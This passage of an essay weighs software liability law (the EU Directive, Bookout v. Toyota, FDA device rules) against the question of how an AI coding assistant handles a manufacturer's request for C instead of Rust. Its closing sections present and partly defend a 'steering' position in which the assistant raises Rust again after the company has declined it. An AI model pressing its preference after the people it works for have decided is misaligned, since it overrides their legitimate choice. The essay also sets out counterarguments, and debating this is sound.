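American security agencies have been much more explicit about programming languages than European lawmakers, but their advice is mostly voluntary. The Biden administration proposed holding software makers liable for insecure products in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, but Congress hasn't passed a general law that does so. People harmed by software mostly have to rely on state law, and licence terms often exclude or limit the maker's liability for financial losses.

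Physical injury is different because ordinary product liability applies to a machine that contains faulty software. Weerman discusses *Bookout v. Toyota* (2013), a case about a 2005 Camry that accelerated unexpectedly, injuring the driver and killing a passenger. Michael Barr, an expert witness, testified that the car's software had many memory-related faults, which could have corrupted the variable controlling the throttle. The jury found against Toyota, although an earlier federal investigation with NASA's help hadn't found an electronic cause. Barr's evidence also included thousands of breaches of coding rules and functions too complex to test, so the case is stronger evidence against carelessly written C than against the language itself.

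Since 2023, makers of internet-capable medical devices have had to give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components, but the law doesn't require them to use a particular programming language.

### Whether liability gives a manufacturer the right to decide

It seems fair that whoever pays for a harm should decide how to prevent it. A manufacturer that compensates injured customers has to weigh their losses against its own costs, and it knows far more about its product than an assistant does. Its request for C therefore deserves more weight than the same request from someone who will lose nothing if the code fails.

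But liability covers only part of the harm. A company doesn't pay under the Directive for the passwords its router leaks, and claims generally expire ten years after the product reaches the market. Compensation also can't undo a patient's death. Januschewsky, who runs a one-person business building software with an AI coding assistant, expects the new liability to apply to businesses of that size, but a serious flaw could cause far more damage than such a business could pay for.

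The person typing the request often won't bear the consequences. An employee who asks for C may be following company policy or ignoring it. Open-source volunteers aren't liable for their library even if it ends up in a million routers. The router's manufacturer is liable for the library once the router ships, and the Cyber Resilience Act will require the manufacturer to check it with due care. The volunteers can still choose the library's language, but the manufacturer decides whether a router that uses the library is safe enough to sell.

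Liability is thus a good reason both to let the manufacturer decide and to tell it about the risk. Some companies may prefer not to be told, because a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence under the Directive, which might include a log in which the team rejected an assistant's suggestion to use Rust. The log wouldn't prove that the product was defective, but in an American negligence case it could help show that the company knew of a safer alternative. An assistant's maker shouldn't agree to withhold warnings to help a company avoid creating this evidence, since the customers at risk would gain nothing.

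### What the assistant's maker owes

The Directive treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers of those systems. Their liability for the code their systems write is less clear, because the Directive excludes "mere source code" from its definition of a product. The finished router is a product, and its maker is liable for the parser inside. An injured customer might instead argue that the assistant itself was defective because it wrote the overflow. The customer would have to show that this defect caused their loss even though a programmer, a reviewer and a router company all had the chance to catch the overflow. No court has yet decided this question under the new rules.

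If a court did treat the assistant's maker as a component supplier, the maker could avoid liability by showing that the defect followed from the router company's instructions. This defense would help if the programmer had told the assistant to remove a length check, but much less if the programmer had only asked for C, since carefully written C includes the check.

The moral case for shared responsibility is easier to make, because an assistant's maker sets a policy for many programs at once. With the invented figures above, one team that chooses C takes a 1% risk of an extra break-in and can reasonably hope to avoid it. A company whose assistant writes 10,000 such components in C should expect about 100 extra break-ins. The company can foresee that some will happen, even though it can't know which routers attackers will break into.

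The assistant's maker is most clearly responsible for the default language and the quality of the code, which it controls. It is less responsible when an informed manufacturer insists on C, and more responsible when there was good reason to think the user didn't know the risk and the assistant didn't mention it.

### What each position can answer

Supporters of steering can argue that nobody represents the router's owners when the team picks a language. The law mostly compensates them afterwards, and only for some losses. The assistant's maker can see the harm its policy causes across thousands of products, so it shouldn't treat each request as a private matter between the programmer and the assistant.

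Those who favor deferring to users can reply that protecting the public is the job of legislators, regulators and courts. European lawmakers considered software security at length and left manufacturers free to choose their technology. A private company that presses for its preferred languages exercises power over the industry without any vote or appeal. This is a serious argument against refusing requests or pressuring users repeatedly, but a weak one against making a recommendation, because a law that lets manufacturers choose doesn't stop anyone from advising them.

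Supporters of advising once can accept both concerns, because the manufacturer gets the information it needs and keeps the decision it will have to answer for. They still have to explain why outsiders should be satisfied with advice that a manufacturer may ignore. Their best reply is that when the manufacturer ignores the advice, the assistant continues to protect outsiders by writing checks into the code and declining to remove them.

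The disagreement is clearest when a company wants the software for a new home router written in C, has no technical reason for that choice, and has already declined Rust once. An assistant that defers would never have suggested Rust, and one that advises once would now write the code in C. An assistant that steers might suggest Rust again before the router goes on sale, because the router's future owners still haven't had a say. More data on memory errors could show how much those owners stand to lose, but it wouldn't settle how often an assistant may object on their behalf.
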